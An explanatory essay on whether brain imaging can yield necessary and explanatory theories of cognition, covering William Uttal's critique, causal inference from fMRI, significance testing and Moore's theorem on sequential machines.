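# Can brain imaging establish necessary and explanatory theories of cognition?

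## What does it mean for a theory of cognition to be necessary, sufficient, descriptive or explanatory?

Cognitive neuroscience is the study of how the brain produces perception, memory, language, reasoning and other mental activity. Its best-known tool is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in the oxygen content of blood in the brain while a person performs a task. Since the 1990s, researchers have used it to link many mental processes to patterns of brain activity. How much those links reveal about the way the mind works has long been disputed. The most persistent critic was the American psychologist William Uttal, who came to the field from physics and engineering, according to *Honoring William Uttal's Contributions to Cognitive Neuroscience*, a Brain Science Podcast episode released after his death at 86. He held that theories built on brain images can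 describe mental activity, or propose something capable of producing it, but do not explain it or rule out the alternatives. The dispute depends on what "necessary", "sufficient", "descriptive" and "explanatory" mean, and people on both sides use these words loosely.

### Theories of cognition and what a scanner records

A theory of cognition is an account of the processes by which a person perceives, remembers, chooses or works something out. One example is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's "triple-code" model of mental arithmetic. As Edward Hubbard describes it in *Cognitive Science Online* (2003), a person looking at a written sum recognises the numerals, grasps the quantities they stand for, and then either computes the answer or retrieves a memorised fact such as 2 + 2 = 4. Dehaene drew on reaction times, the difficulties of people with brain damage and early brain scans. The model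 also assigns recognising numerals to the underside of the temporal lobe, calculating to the angular gyrus (a fold of the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain) and retrieving memorised facts to the frontal lobes. A person could accept the model's claims about steps without accepting its claims about locations, or the reverse.

Other theories explain cognition at the level of cells. *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Donald Hebb, whose *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) explained psychological phenomena by neural mechanisms and anatomical circuits. The assumption that lower-level properties explain higher-level functions has guided work on nervous systems since the late nineteenth century, as Parker notes in *Neurobiological reduction*.

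Suppose a research team wants to know which parts of the brain take part in calculation. A volunteer lies in the scanner and alternates between two tasks, perhaps half a minute at a time: subtracting one two-digit number from another, and just reading such numbers. Where neurons become more active, nearby blood vessels bring in more oxygenated blood than the tissue uses up. Haemoglobin's magnetic properties depend on whether it carries oxygen, so the scanner's signal rises slightly, with a lag of several seconds. Every second or two the scanner records one value for each voxel, the smallest volume of tissue it can distinguish, typically a cube a few millimetres across. Software then compares the two tasks voxel by voxel and computes how often noise alone would produce a difference as large. The team picks a threshold and marks the voxels that pass it in colour on a picture of the brain's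 anatomy.

The result is a map of differences between the two tasks, so an uncoloured region may have been equally active during both, and a different comparison task would have produced a different map. Uttal also warned that a poorly chosen threshold can give a region sharp edges that exist only in the statistics, which Hubbard accepts as fair for some kinds of analysis. Goodrich's 2017 review of *The Neuron and the Mind*, Uttal's last book, describes two correlations that connect the map to the mind, one between blood flow and neural activity and the other between neural activity and the task.

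### A tide table and a theory of tides

The four adjectives are easier to pin down away from the brain. A harbour master with years of readings from a tide gauge can predict high water by adding up regular waves:

h(t) = h₀ + A₁cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

Here h(t) is the height of the water at time t, h₀ is the average height, and each further term is a wave with its own size (A), speed (ω) and starting point (φ). The harbour master can find all these numbers from the old readings and use them to print next year's tide table. No term represents the Moon, so the formula is a **descriptive theory**, which summarises or predicts a regularity without identifying what produces it.

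The gravitational account is an **explanatory theory**, one that identifies what produces a phenomenon and how the phenomenon would change if its causes changed. The Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, this difference stretches the oceans into bulges, and the Earth's rotation carries the harbour through them. The tide-raising force falls with the cube of distance, so a Moon twice as far away would raise the tides with one eighth of the force. The harbour master's formula can't be used to work this out, because its numbers come from readings taken with the Moon at its present distance. Accuracy doesn't show which theory is explanatory. For any particular harbour, the formula will usually predict the tides more accurately than a calculation from gravity alone, because the depth of the sea and the shape of the coast also affect the tides, and the old readings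 already reflect them.

Suppose someone who has seen only the gauge in that one harbour proposes that a giant pump beyond the horizon pushes water towards the coast and draws it back on a timetable. This is a **sufficient theory** because its proposed mechanism, if present, would produce the phenomenon, in this case every reading on the gauge. It also has the form of an explanation, since it names a cause and implies that the tides would stop if the pump did. The theory is false, but readings from that gauge alone cannot rule it out. That requires other evidence, such as the tides on other coasts or a voyage that finds no pump. As such evidence eliminates rivals, the gravitational account comes closer to being a **necessary theory**, one whose mechanism must be the real one because the evidence excludes every rival.

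"Descriptive" and "explanatory" therefore concern what a theory contains, while "sufficient" and "necessary" concern how it relates to the evidence and to competing theories. The pump theory is explanatory in form but only sufficient. This combination is a problem in cognitive science because a model can propose a definite mechanism and fit the data, yet still be wrong about how human cognition works.

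Whether any theory counts as necessary depends on what "every rival" includes. If it includes rivals nobody has thought of, no finite body of evidence can make a theory necessary in any science, so the complaint that brain imaging fails to do so is true but doesn't identify a weakness particular to imaging. If it includes only rivals that someone has stated and that fit with the rest of science, then some theories are necessary, such as the gravitational account of tides, and it is worth asking whether any theory of cognition is too.

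### Parts and programs

Neuroscientists also call pieces of tissue "necessary", but in a different sense. A **necessary component** is a part of a system without which a given function fails. A harbour mouth is necessary in this sense, because if a wall blocks it, the water inside stops rising and falling. This result doesn't show what moves the sea, since the Moon theory and the offshore pump theory both predict it. A **sufficient component** is one whose activation is enough, in stated conditions, to produce the function. For example, if a dock lies behind a sluice gate and the sea outside is high, opening the gate is enough to fill the dock. At low tide, opening the gate would not fill it.

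The two meanings of "necessary" are easy to confuse in the arithmetic case. Hubbard cites an experiment in which magnetic stimulation over the angular gyrus disrupted people's ability to work out new sums but left them able to answer overlearned ones such as 2 + 2. If the result holds up, something at that site is a necessary component for working out new sums, but this does not make any particular theory of calculation necessary. One theory might be that people count down from the larger number, and another that they handle tens and units separately, and both could locate the process in the angular gyrus.

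Goodrich's account of Uttal's last book contains the same shift between necessary parts and necessary theories. Uttal wrote there that neither overt behaviour nor covert cognition permits a deduction about the brain components that are in some ultimate sense "necessary for mind". That claim is about parts, whereas his better-known thesis is about theories. A complete list of indispensable parts would not refute that thesis.

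Early work in artificial intelligence used the idea of a sufficient theory. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) described a computer program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Newell and colleagues wrote that problem solving had seemed mysterious because nobody understood how sequences of simple processes could add up to the solution of a complex problem. Their program consisted of simple processes and it solved problems, so "nothing more need be added". This is a good existence proof, because the program is a counterexample to the claim that no mechanical process could solve such problems. It doesn't show that people solve them in the same way, as Newell and colleagues recognised. The tasks that other psychologists had given to human subjects differed somewhat from those the program handled, and Newell and colleagues said that a detailed comparison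 of behaviour was not yet possible.

When Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, the citation praised their "demonstrations of the sufficiency of these mechanisms". Their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, went further by proposing that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. This claim covers every possible mind, which is more than a theory of human cognition needs to cover. An account of human memory could be exactly right about humans even if octopuses or computers remember in some other way.

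Newell and Simon supported their hypothesis partly by pointing out that nobody had proposed a specific competitor. The lack of a competitor made it necessary only in a weak sense, and only for a while. Within about a decade, many cognitive scientists had turned to networks of simple connected units, which Hubbard describes as holding information in patterns of connection strength rather than in sentence-like rules. A theory may lack rivals because the evidence has eliminated them or because nobody has thought of any yet, and researchers in the field can find it hard to tell which.

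### Uttal's thesis

Uttal stated his position most sharply in a 2014 paper, where he argued that mathematical models of the brain can be sufficient but cannot be necessary, and that "a necessary and explanatory neural theory of mental activity is not on the horizon". On this view, cognitive neuroscience can describe mental activity and build models that reproduce it, but it lacks the means to find out which model, if any, matches the brain's actual mechanism.

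He had five grounds.

- **Lost information.** Each spot on a scan pools the activity of thousands of neurons, so the record no longer contains what the individual cells did or how they interacted.
- **Underdetermination.** The available evidence fits several incompatible theories, and Uttal appealed to a theorem by the mathematician Edward Moore about machines that an observer can study only from outside.
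- **False analogy.** A resemblance between a pattern of brain activity and a mental process does not show that the activity produces the process.
- **Ill-defined mental terms.** Words such as "attention" and "thinking" have several meanings each, and none of them need correspond to anything in the anatomy.
- **Unreliable data.** Results vary between people within an experiment, and again between experiments.

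Of these grounds, the thesis depends most on underdetermination. Better experiments could make the data reliable, psychologists can define their terms more precisely, and lost information is a fault of particular instruments. Fixing all of these problems would still leave theories underdetermined if several mechanisms could produce the improved data.

Uttal's "not on the horizon" in 2014 was a forecast about the foreseeable future, not a proof of impossibility. His earlier claims had sounded both narrower and bolder.

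Uttal's *The New Phrenology* (2001) addresses only localization, or whether psychologists can define and isolate mental processes well enough to associate them with particular brain regions. In Hubbard's summary, the book argues that the brain has separable parts to a limited extent but the mind does not, at least where higher processes are concerned, so no one can assign parts of the mind to parts of the brain. Uttal was less definite about the mind when he replied to two reviewers a year after the book appeared. He and the reviewers agreed that the existence of cognitive modules was an open question, but they differed over whether to be hopeful about it.

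Uttal's next and boldest statement, *Neural Theories of Mind*, rejected three families of theory. It rejected theories based on electrical fields in the brain because they rest on a superficial analogy, single-cell theories because they grew out of a huge and uncontrolled programme of experiments, and neural network theories because there are too many possible combinations to analyse. According to the publisher's summary, he concluded that the obstacles are intractable but "well within the confines of natural science", so he was not arguing for a soul.

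In *Mind and Brain* (2011), Uttal turned his criticism on imaging itself, a field that he thought had produced more hyperbole than critical analysis. In an interview about the book, summarised by the Brain Science Podcast, he said that much of the brain responds to any stimulus and that every area takes part in several functions, which makes it doubtful whether "where does it happen?" is a good question. Uttal (2013) then surveyed the published results and concluded that imaging had provided no consistent evidence of correlation with cognition. This claim is stronger than the thesis of the following year requires, because brain images could correlate closely with mental tasks and still fail to single out one theory.

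Uttal completed the series with two books in 2016. *Macroneural Theories in Cognitive Neuroscience* covers theories based on the pooled responses of many neurons, including those measured by fMRI, and uses the word "prototheory" for a halfway stage between data and an explanatory theory. *The Neuron and the Mind* covers theories about individual neurons and their connections. According to Goodrich, Uttal divided the field there into purely descriptive theories of behaviour, which give no insight into mechanisms; cognitively reductive theories, which use hypothetical mental constructs; and neuroreductive theories, which are based on neurons, individually or in bulk. Only neuroreductive theories could provide the kind of explanation he wanted, but he thought the existing ones were largely metaphors shaped by whatever instruments happened to be available. He also wrote that empirical studies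 would ultimately settle the matter between optimists and pessimists, which suggests he did not think he had proved such an explanation impossible.

### How reviewers received the books

Most reviewers accepted Uttal's individual criticisms in *The New Phrenology* but not his conclusion. In a review also titled *The new phrenology*, the neurologist Geraint Rees applauded the challenge to the field's assumptions, but wrote that the book's evidence was very selective and that Uttal tended to treat a problem with one experiment as a problem with the whole technique. He said readers should take the claims "with many pinches of salt". Kljajevic, in another review titled *The New Phrenology*, called the book an exhaustive review of the arguments against localization. This is compatible with Rees's complaint, because a thorough case against localization can still be one-sided.

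Hubbard wrote the most detailed reply. He pointed out that Uttal had confused the central sulcus with the Sylvian fissure, two of the best-known grooves in the brain, but his main objections were about method. He argued that psychologists have made progress with their categories by splitting them. Memory, for example, looked like one thing until patients with damage to the hippocampus proved unable to form new memories of facts and events but could still learn new skills. Researchers no longer look for the seat of memory or of mathematics, but for the sites of smaller operations within them. Hubbard also accused Uttal of a "scientist in a vacuum" fallacy, which is to judge each method as if no other existed. Scans, studies of brain damage and stimulation have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to err in the same place by chance. Uttal's remedy, a return to studying inputs and outputs,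 dismayed Hubbard, who considered it thinly disguised behaviourism.

Some readers were friendlier to the later books. Whitaker (2014), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, found Uttal's pooling of already pooled analyses a bit controversial, but wanted everyone who runs cognitive experiments with brain images to take his conclusion about unreliable data seriously. The publisher of *Macroneural Theories* quotes a reviewer, Christopher Was, who found the assessment of the field balanced and fair, though publishers tend to choose favourable quotations. Goodrich made the opposite criticism to Hubbard's, that Uttal was not sceptical enough. In Goodrich's view, it is the person who perceives and thinks, and Uttal made the same mistake as his opponents when he looked to the brain for what does the perceiving and thinking.

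*The heuristic of decomposition and localization* concedes more than any other defense of localization. It accepts that many imaging studies draw hasty conclusions from thin evidence, but it defends the search for locations as a research strategy because researchers learn more about the mechanism from a failed attempt to locate a function in one place than from a successful one. If that is right, much of the quarrel over *The New Phrenology* did not concern the thesis of 2014. Hubbard may well have shown that researchers can find where the operations of arithmetic take place, but a reliable map of those places would still be compatible with more than one theory of how a person subtracts 19 from 47.

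## Can brain imaging by itself support causal claims?

Neuroscientists who use fMRI routinely call it "correlational", meaning that it shows which brain activity accompanies a task but not what causes what. Weber and Thompson-Schill (2010), in *Functional Neuroimaging Can Support Causal Claims about Brain Function*, argue that the word understates what the method can show. They hold that imaging gives causal information without causal certainty, and that how much it gives depends on which link in the experiment is in question.

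### What the experimenter controls

In the subtraction experiment, the researchers decide the order of the volunteer's tasks. If they set it at random, nothing in the volunteer's brain can have influenced it. A reliable difference in activity between the tasks is therefore an effect of the task, for the same reason that a difference between the two arms of a randomised drug trial is an effect of the drug. Weber and Thompson-Schill call this influence "unarguably causal". In one pair of experiments they cite, software worked out the tilt of a line on a screen from activity in the viewer's visual cortex. Denying that the lines caused the activity would mean rejecting the result.

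Researchers control the instructions but not the mental process. A volunteer told just to read two numbers may subtract them out of habit. Philosophers also disagree about whether an experimenter can manipulate a mental state in the sense that causal claims require. If every mental state depends on some brain state, nobody can change the mental state without also changing the brain state. *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference* (Dijkstra and de Bruin, 2016) compares two philosophers who both define causes by what would change under an intervention, meaning a change made to one part of a system from outside to see what else changes. On James Woodward's account, both ordinary imaging experiments and brain stimulation can support causal conclusions about mental states and brain states, while on Michael Baumgartner's account only brain stimulation can.

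In an imaging study, researchers set the task but only observe the brain activity and the response. If activity rises with reaction time, they have observed both variables and manipulated neither, and Weber and Thompson-Schill agree that such data alone cannot show which influences which. The same is true when activity in two regions rises together.

They still think the data bear on whether the activity influences behaviour. Researchers who plan to disrupt a region with magnetic pulses often choose the target from a scan, which would make no sense if a region's activity during a task were no guide to its involvement. Weber and Thompson-Schill also offer an argument from probability. Studies of stimulation and brain damage estimate how likely a behaviour B is given activity A, imaging studies estimate how likely the activity is given the behaviour, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

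P(B | A) = P(A | B) × P(B) / P(A)

Suppose a region is active 80% of the time when people calculate and 20% of the time when they don't, and they calculate half the time. The region is then active half the time overall. By Bayes' theorem, seeing it active raises the probability that the person is calculating from 50% to 80%.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because one thing can raise the probability of another without causing it. Seeing open umbrellas makes rain more probable, for example, but opening an umbrella doesn't cause rain. The formula describes what to expect when the activity is observed, whereas a causal claim is about what would happen if someone produced it. The association counts against the hypothesis that the region is unrelated to calculation, but it doesn't favour the hypothesis that the activity helps to produce the answer over the hypothesis that it is a by-product.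 Weber and Thompson-Schill concede that stimulation is more powerful than imaging for testing causal claims, but add that it has this advantage only once researchers know where to stimulate. Stimulation results also need careful interpretation. As they point out, magnetic pulses to the primary visual cortex would impair many memory and language tasks, but nobody would conclude that memory or language takes place there.

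### A chain and a fork

A hypothetical experiment illustrates the difference between a cause and a by-product. Researchers give volunteers easy subtractions (47 − 12) and hard ones that require borrowing (42 − 19), in random order. On each of 2,000 trials, they record whether the problem was easy or hard, whether activity in one parietal region was high or low, and whether the volunteer answered quickly or slowly.

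In a **chain** (task → activity → response), the hard sum raises activity in the region, and that activity takes the extra time, perhaps because the region does the borrowing. In a **fork** (activity ← task → response), the hard sum slows the person down through another part of the brain and separately raises activity in this region, where it may only reflect effort. The table gives invented results for both.

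| Kind of sum | Activity | Trials | Slow answers if chain | Slow answers if fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | High | 800 | 640 (80%) | 544 (68%) |
| Hard | Low | 200 | 40 (20%) | 136 (68%) |
| Easy | High | 200 | 160 (80%) | 64 (32%) |
| Easy | Low | 800 | 160 (20%) | 256 (32%) |

In both the chain and the fork, activity is high on 80% of hard sums and 20% of easy ones, and answers are slow on 68% of hard sums and 32% of easy ones. High activity also goes with slow answers in both. In the chain, answers are slow on 80% of high-activity trials and 20% of low-activity trials, compared with 61% and 39% in the fork. Reporting all three correlations would therefore not favour the chain over the fork, unless the team knew beforehand how strong each correlation should be.

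The difference appears when the team holds one variable fixed. In the chain, once the activity is known, the kind of sum makes no further difference: with high activity, 80% of answers are slow whether the sum was hard or easy. In the fork, once the kind of sum is known, the activity makes no further difference: 68% of answers to hard sums are slow whether activity was high or low. Statisticians write these two conditional independences as

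- chain: task ⊥ response | activity
- fork: activity ⊥ response | task

Researchers need assumptions to infer causes from patterns in imaging data, and Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) set these out in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. The causal Markov condition states that a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are fixed. Faithfulness states that the data contain no independences beyond those the Markov condition implies, such as those that would arise if two influences cancelled exactly. Faithfulness is a risky assumption for the brain, where excitation and inhibition often balance.

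Under these assumptions, a clean chain pattern would be strong evidence for the chain. Because the team randomised the sums and the activity came before the answer, a hidden influence on both activity and response, such as tiredness, would disrupt the pattern and could not produce it. But real scans are unlikely to give a clean pattern of either kind. Blood oxygen is an imprecise measure of neural activity, so trials with the same signal can differ in neural activity, and the kind of sum will still predict the response even if the chain is true. Other regions probably contribute to the delay too. Tiredness may also both change the signal and slow the answers, which would leave activity correlated with response among hard sums even if the fork is true. If both correlations remain, the team cannot tell whether the activity is a partial cause of the delay or a by-product. Apparent independence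 is also unreliable in a small experiment, because a real dependence can be too weak to detect.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. **Association** questions are about what an observer can expect, such as how often answers are slow on trials with high activity. **Intervention** questions are about what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, which Pearl writes with the operator do(). An example is how often answers would be slow if someone forced the activity high. **Counterfactual** questions are about how a case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. For example, if activity was high and the answer was slow on a particular trial, would the answer have been fast if the activity had been low?

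In general, data from one level can't answer questions at the next. In the fork, P(slow | activity high) is 61%, but P(slow | do(activity high)) is 50%, the overall rate, because forcing the activity up doesn't affect the answers. In the chain, both probabilities are 80%. The three correlations that the two structures share therefore don't determine the result of stimulation.

Stimulation experiments have a similar limit, because their results can fit different accounts of what would have happened on a given trial if the activity had been different. Suppose an experiment confirms the chain, with 80% slow answers when the team forces activity high and 20% when it forces activity low. At least two patterns could produce these results. In the first, one trial in five is slow whatever the region does, one in five is fast whatever it does, and on the other three the answer follows the activity,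 slow when it is high and fast when it is low. Then 75% of the slow answers given under high activity would have been fast under low activity. In the second, the answer follows the activity on four trials in five and does the reverse on the fifth, so all of those slow answers would have been fast.

With extra assumptions, a researcher can answer questions one level above the data, as the Markov condition and faithfulness allowed for the clean chain. An explanatory theory has to answer questions at the level of intervention or higher, so anyone who builds one from scans alone relies on such assumptions.

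### What encoding and decoding results license

Most imaging studies analyse more than one region, using one of two kinds of statistical model. An **encoding model** predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, and the coloured map from the subtraction experiment is a simple case. A **decoding model** predicts the condition from the activity, as the software did with the tilted lines. Weichwald and colleagues worked out which causal claims each kind supports, and found that the answer also depends on whether the condition is a stimulus, which comes before the activity, or a response, which comes after it.

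| Model | If a region matters to the model | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding, stimulus | The stimulus affects the region | The stimulus doesn't affect the region |
| Decoding, stimulus | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Encoding, response | Inconclusive: a cause, or a by-product of one | The region isn't a cause of the response |
| Decoding, response | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The top row is the link that Weber and Thompson-Schill call "unarguably causal." The right-hand column assumes perfect detection of dependence, which no real study achieves.

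Decoding is weak support for causal claims because a decoder may rely on a brain region that the stimulus never influenced. Suppose one microphone picks up a singer and the hum of an air conditioner, while another, out in the corridor, picks up only the hum. A sound engineer can use the corridor recording to subtract the hum and hear the singer better, even though the singer had no effect on that recording. A decoder can likewise use one region's activity to remove background variation from another's. It may also ignore a region that the stimulus did influence, if that region only repeats information another has already supplied. An observer can also decode information that the brain itself doesn't use, so successful decoding doesn't show that a region is part of the mechanism.

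Encoding and decoding models can reveal more about causes together than either can alone. If a region responds to a stimulus but adds nothing to a decoder that already uses all the other regions, the stimulus affects it only indirectly, through some of those regions. Weichwald and colleagues applied this reasoning to scalp recordings of brain rhythms from eighteen men, who saw instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms of 8–14 cycles per second over the areas for movement or vision, or both, appeared to respond to the instruction directly, meaning not through any other activity the team measured. Rhythms in two higher areas, the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, responded only through other cortical activity.

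They also criticized a claim from a review of research on emotional memory. The review said that a correlation between two regions supported the view that the amygdala improves memory by modulating the hippocampus. That view describes a chain (amygdala → hippocampus → memory), which predicts that once hippocampal activity is known, amygdala activity will provide no further information about memory. A fork in which the hippocampus drives both the amygdala and memory makes the same prediction. Confirming it would therefore show only that the amygdala isn't a *direct* cause of memory.

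### Arrows between regions

Researchers call a correlation between two regions' signals functional connectivity. It doesn't show the direction of any influence between the regions or guarantee that a nerve pathway connects them. Discover magazine described an experiment by Warren and colleagues on five people in whom the tip of the temporal lobe had no remaining connections to the rest of the brain. In each person, the tip's signal still correlated, rather weakly, with signals from distant regions. Several methods try to infer the direction of influence from the recordings.

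**Granger causality**, named after the economist Clive Granger, relies on prediction over time. The analyst first predicts region Y's signal from its own past, then adds the past of region X:

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + … + b₁x(t−1) + b₂x(t−2) + … + error

Region X "Granger-causes" region Y if adding past values of X's signal to a prediction based on Y's own past reduces the error by more than chance would. The method assumes that no unmeasured region drives both, and that the order of events in the signal matches their order in the neurons. Blood flow can break the second assumption. If X influences Y within a twentieth of a second, but the vessels around X respond a second later than those around Y, then Y's signal rises first and the method may infer that Y influences X.

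**Dynamic causal modelling** tackles that problem by including the blood vessels. The analyst writes down equations for the neural activity z in a few regions, in their simplest form

dz/dt = (A + uB)z + Cu

Here u is the task, A holds the standing connections between regions, B the changes the task makes to those connections, and C the direct effects of the task on each region. Further equations turn z into a predicted scanner signal. The analyst fits several wiring diagrams to the data and keeps the one that fits best after a penalty for complexity. This method compares only the diagrams the analyst entered, so it would still select one even if all of them left out the real cause.

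Simulated data allow a direct test of methods for inferring connections from brain scans, because the researchers know the true connections. In 2011, Stephen Smith and colleagues simulated scans from many small networks and ran a range of methods on them. Several correlation-based methods were good at finding which regions were connected, but the direction of a connection was harder to recover. Methods based on time lags, including Granger causality, did very poorly.

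In *The arrow‐of‐time in neuroimaging time series identifies causal triggers of brain function*, Bolton, Van De Ville and colleagues (2023) propose a newer way to use the fact that causes come before effects. They fitted one model that predicted each moment of a recording from the moment before, and another that predicted it from the moment after. The errors of the model that runs in the true causal direction should be further from a bell curve than those of its reverse, and the researchers use the size of this gap to measure causal strength. They applied the method to 419 brain regions in 100 people, at rest and during seven tasks. Regions with a positive score count as receivers of influence and those with a negative score as sources. As one would hope, visual regions came out as sources in every task except the language task, which the volunteers heard instead of saw.

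However, Bolton and colleagues also warn that a negative score suggests a broken assumption, such as an unmeasured variable or unequal delays in blood flow. When the average over the whole brain was negative in the social task, they called it surprising and suggested that the method might have missed something like a visual cue. The same could be true of the visual regions, since a brain recording leaves out causes such as pictures on a screen. The measure may be picking up something real, but a negative score can mean either that a region is a source or that the method has failed.

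### When almost the whole brain responds

Even the safest causal claim, that the task affects a region, may be little help in working out what the region does. The philosopher Colin Klein (2010) argues this in *Images are not the evidence in neuroimaging*, starting from the significance test behind the coloured maps. A voxel is coloured when the test rejects the null hypothesis that its activity is the same in both tasks. But the brain is what Klein calls "causally dense", meaning that a change in almost any part has some effect, however slight, on most others. The null hypothesis is therefore false nearly everywhere, and we know this before the scan. Rejecting it for a given voxel shows that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the difference there, which is poor evidence that the voxel's function has anything to do with the task.

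The arithmetic of significance tests makes the point concrete. For a simple comparison, the test statistic is roughly

t = d × √n

where d is the average difference in units of its variation between people, and n is the number of people. Take a tiny effect, d = 0.1. With 20 volunteers t is about 0.4 and the voxel stays blank. With 1,326 volunteers t is about 3.6, enough to pass many thresholds, and the brain is no different.

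The 1,326 participants in Thyreau, Schwartz and colleagues' *Very large fMRI study using the IMAGEN database* (2012) watched faces in the scanner. Activation spread far beyond the areas that anyone would reasonably expect, which the researchers took to illustrate the difference between statistical and practical significance. Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues reached a similar result the same year by scanning each volunteer for about 500 minutes. During a simple task that combined a visual stimulus with a test of attention, signals in over 95% of the brain followed the task's timing, according to *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics*, a project page of the US National Institute of Mental Health. The page attributes the small patches on ordinary maps to noise and overly strict assumptions about the shape of the response, rather than to localized brain function.

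One group found too many active voxels, and the other thought that ordinary studies miss most of them. Klein's argument accounts for both, because in a densely connected system the number of voxels that appear active depends heavily on how much data the team collected. It doesn't follow that the whole brain takes part in watching a face. In the longer recordings, the shape of the response differed between regions, in patterns that matched across the two hemispheres and recurred in different people. This looks more like organised activity than indiscriminate spread. But some of the spread may come from blood vessels. In *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks*, Schilling, Li and colleagues (2023) had volunteers watch a flickering checkerboard, tap their fingers or have a palm brushed. They found signals that followed the task in nearly all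 the regions they examined, including the white matter, which consists mostly of nerve fibres. The usual areas responded most strongly. They suggest that the other responses could reflect neural activity or some coupling between blood vessels, so their result is not clear evidence of dense connections among neurons.

Another philosopher, Edouard Machery, thinks that Klein misreads what researchers test. In *Significance Testing in Neuroimagery* (2012), he argues that the real null hypothesis is a range, roughly that any difference is zero or too small to matter. Scanners are noisy and samples are small, so a typical study can't detect the faint activity that spreads through a dense network. If it detects a change, the change is probably large, and large changes usually come from regions that contribute to the task. This is a good defence of small studies, but it works only because those studies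 are insensitive. In a study with 1,326 people, the faint activity also reaches statistical significance, and researchers have to decide how large a change must be to count. Machery acknowledged in the online discussion of his paper that there is no formal procedure for setting that limit.

Klein replied that the size of a change in activity may be the wrong guide to which regions are involved, because a large change can be an after-effect of processing elsewhere and a small one can be decisive. He had been reading about single cells in the hippocampus that can switch the surrounding tissue to a very different pattern of firing. Machery answered that Klein had given no reason to doubt that large changes typically mark the regions involved, though he agreed that the assumption needed more defence. The assumption probably holds often enough to make brain maps useful, but the maps don't show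 where it fails.

Klein still thinks fMRI is useful. He recommends treating a coloured map as a guide to where further analysis is worthwhile, and he notes that this analysis rarely consists of simple significance tests. In *Brain regions as difference-makers*, he later argued that some imaging experiments can give evidence about which regions make a difference to a psychological process. He proposed this to replace the claim that they show where a function is located. In his exchange with Machery, he also suggested checking whether activity follows a curve that a theory predicted in advance. For subtraction, a team could predict that activity in the parietal region will rise by an equal amount with each extra act of borrowing, then test people on problems that require borrowing zero, one, two or three times. Faint activity from elsewhere could match that pattern only if its source followed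 it too. However, a region that tracks effort might also match it, so the team would have to change the parietal region's activity directly to find out whether that region does the borrowing.

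## Why can different mechanisms produce the same data?

Even if the team changes the parietal region's activity and finds that the region does the borrowing, several accounts of how it borrows could still fit every measurement. Uttal expected multiple theories to remain in such cases, based partly on Moore's theorem about machines.

### A box with a button and a lamp

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine receives an input and moves to a new state determined by that input and its current state. Each state has an output. An experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but can't look inside. In what Moore called a multiple experiment, the experimenter can try a different series of inputs on each of several identical copies that start in the same state.

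Moore proved that for any machine and any such experiment, there are other machines that would have given the same results. Two boxes, each with one button and one lamp, show why. Box A has two states, lamp off and lamp on, and each press switches between them. Box B has five states in order, with the lamp off, on, off, on and off. Each press moves it to the next state until it reaches the last, where it stays. If Box A starts with its lamp off and Box B starts in its first state, their lamps match through the first four presses and differ on the fifth, so an experiment with four or fewer presses can't tell them apart.

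| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Box B | off | on | off | on | off | off |

The boxes behave the same for the first four presses and differ on the fifth. For any number of presses k, a box with a row of k + 1 states will match box A for k presses and differ from it on the next. So no fixed number of presses can establish that an unknown box is box A.

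Moore's theorem describes the rival machines as "experimentally distinguishable" from the original, so for each rival some further experiment would reveal the difference, as the fifth press does for box B. Misquoting the term as "indistinguishable" makes the theorem much stronger, because it would then mean that no possible experiment could tell some rivals from the original. A permanent barrier to a necessary theory would require that stronger version. Moore's result is closer to the old problem of induction, that no finite run of tests rules out a surprise on the next one.

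Some machines work differently inside but behave in exactly the same way. Box C has four states in a ring, with the lamp off, on, off and on, and each press of the button moves it to the next state. Its lamp will alternate for ever, just like box A's, so nobody can tell the two boxes apart by pressing the button.

### What changes when the experimenter knows more

Moore concluded that no experiment can identify a completely unknown machine from among all sequential machines. An experimenter can learn more if they know an upper limit on the machine's number of states. Suppose a box has at most five states and its lamp has alternated through five presses. Including the one before the first press, there were six readings, so the box must have been in the same state at least twice. The lamp was the same both times, and since it alternated with each press, those two readings were an even number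 of presses apart. The box will keep repeating what it did between them, so the lamp will alternate for ever.

Moore showed something similar for larger machines, provided that some series of inputs leads from any state to any other. If the experimenter knows the number of states n, inputs m and outputs p, and no two states are duplicates like those in box C, a single long experiment can identify the machine. The length Moore could guarantee grows with the number of candidates, which is at most

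nⁿᵐ × pⁿ / n!

A machine with ten states, two buttons and one lamp has up to 2.8 × 10¹⁶ possible designs. Trying one input for each design, at a million inputs a second, would take almost 900 years. An experimenter who already has the full wiring diagram, and only wants to find out which state the machine has ended up in, needs far fewer inputs. Moore's limit for that task is n(n − 1)/2 inputs, or 45 for ten states.

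These results all assume that the experimenter can't look inside the box. A psychologist who records only answers and reaction times is roughly in the position Moore described, but a neuroscientist with an electrode is not. Looking inside box C once would reveal four states and rule out box A, which no number of button presses could do. Internal readings leave fewer possible machines, because each candidate must match those readings as well as the original outputs. The theorem still applies, since an internal reading is just another output, so different machines could still produce the same data.

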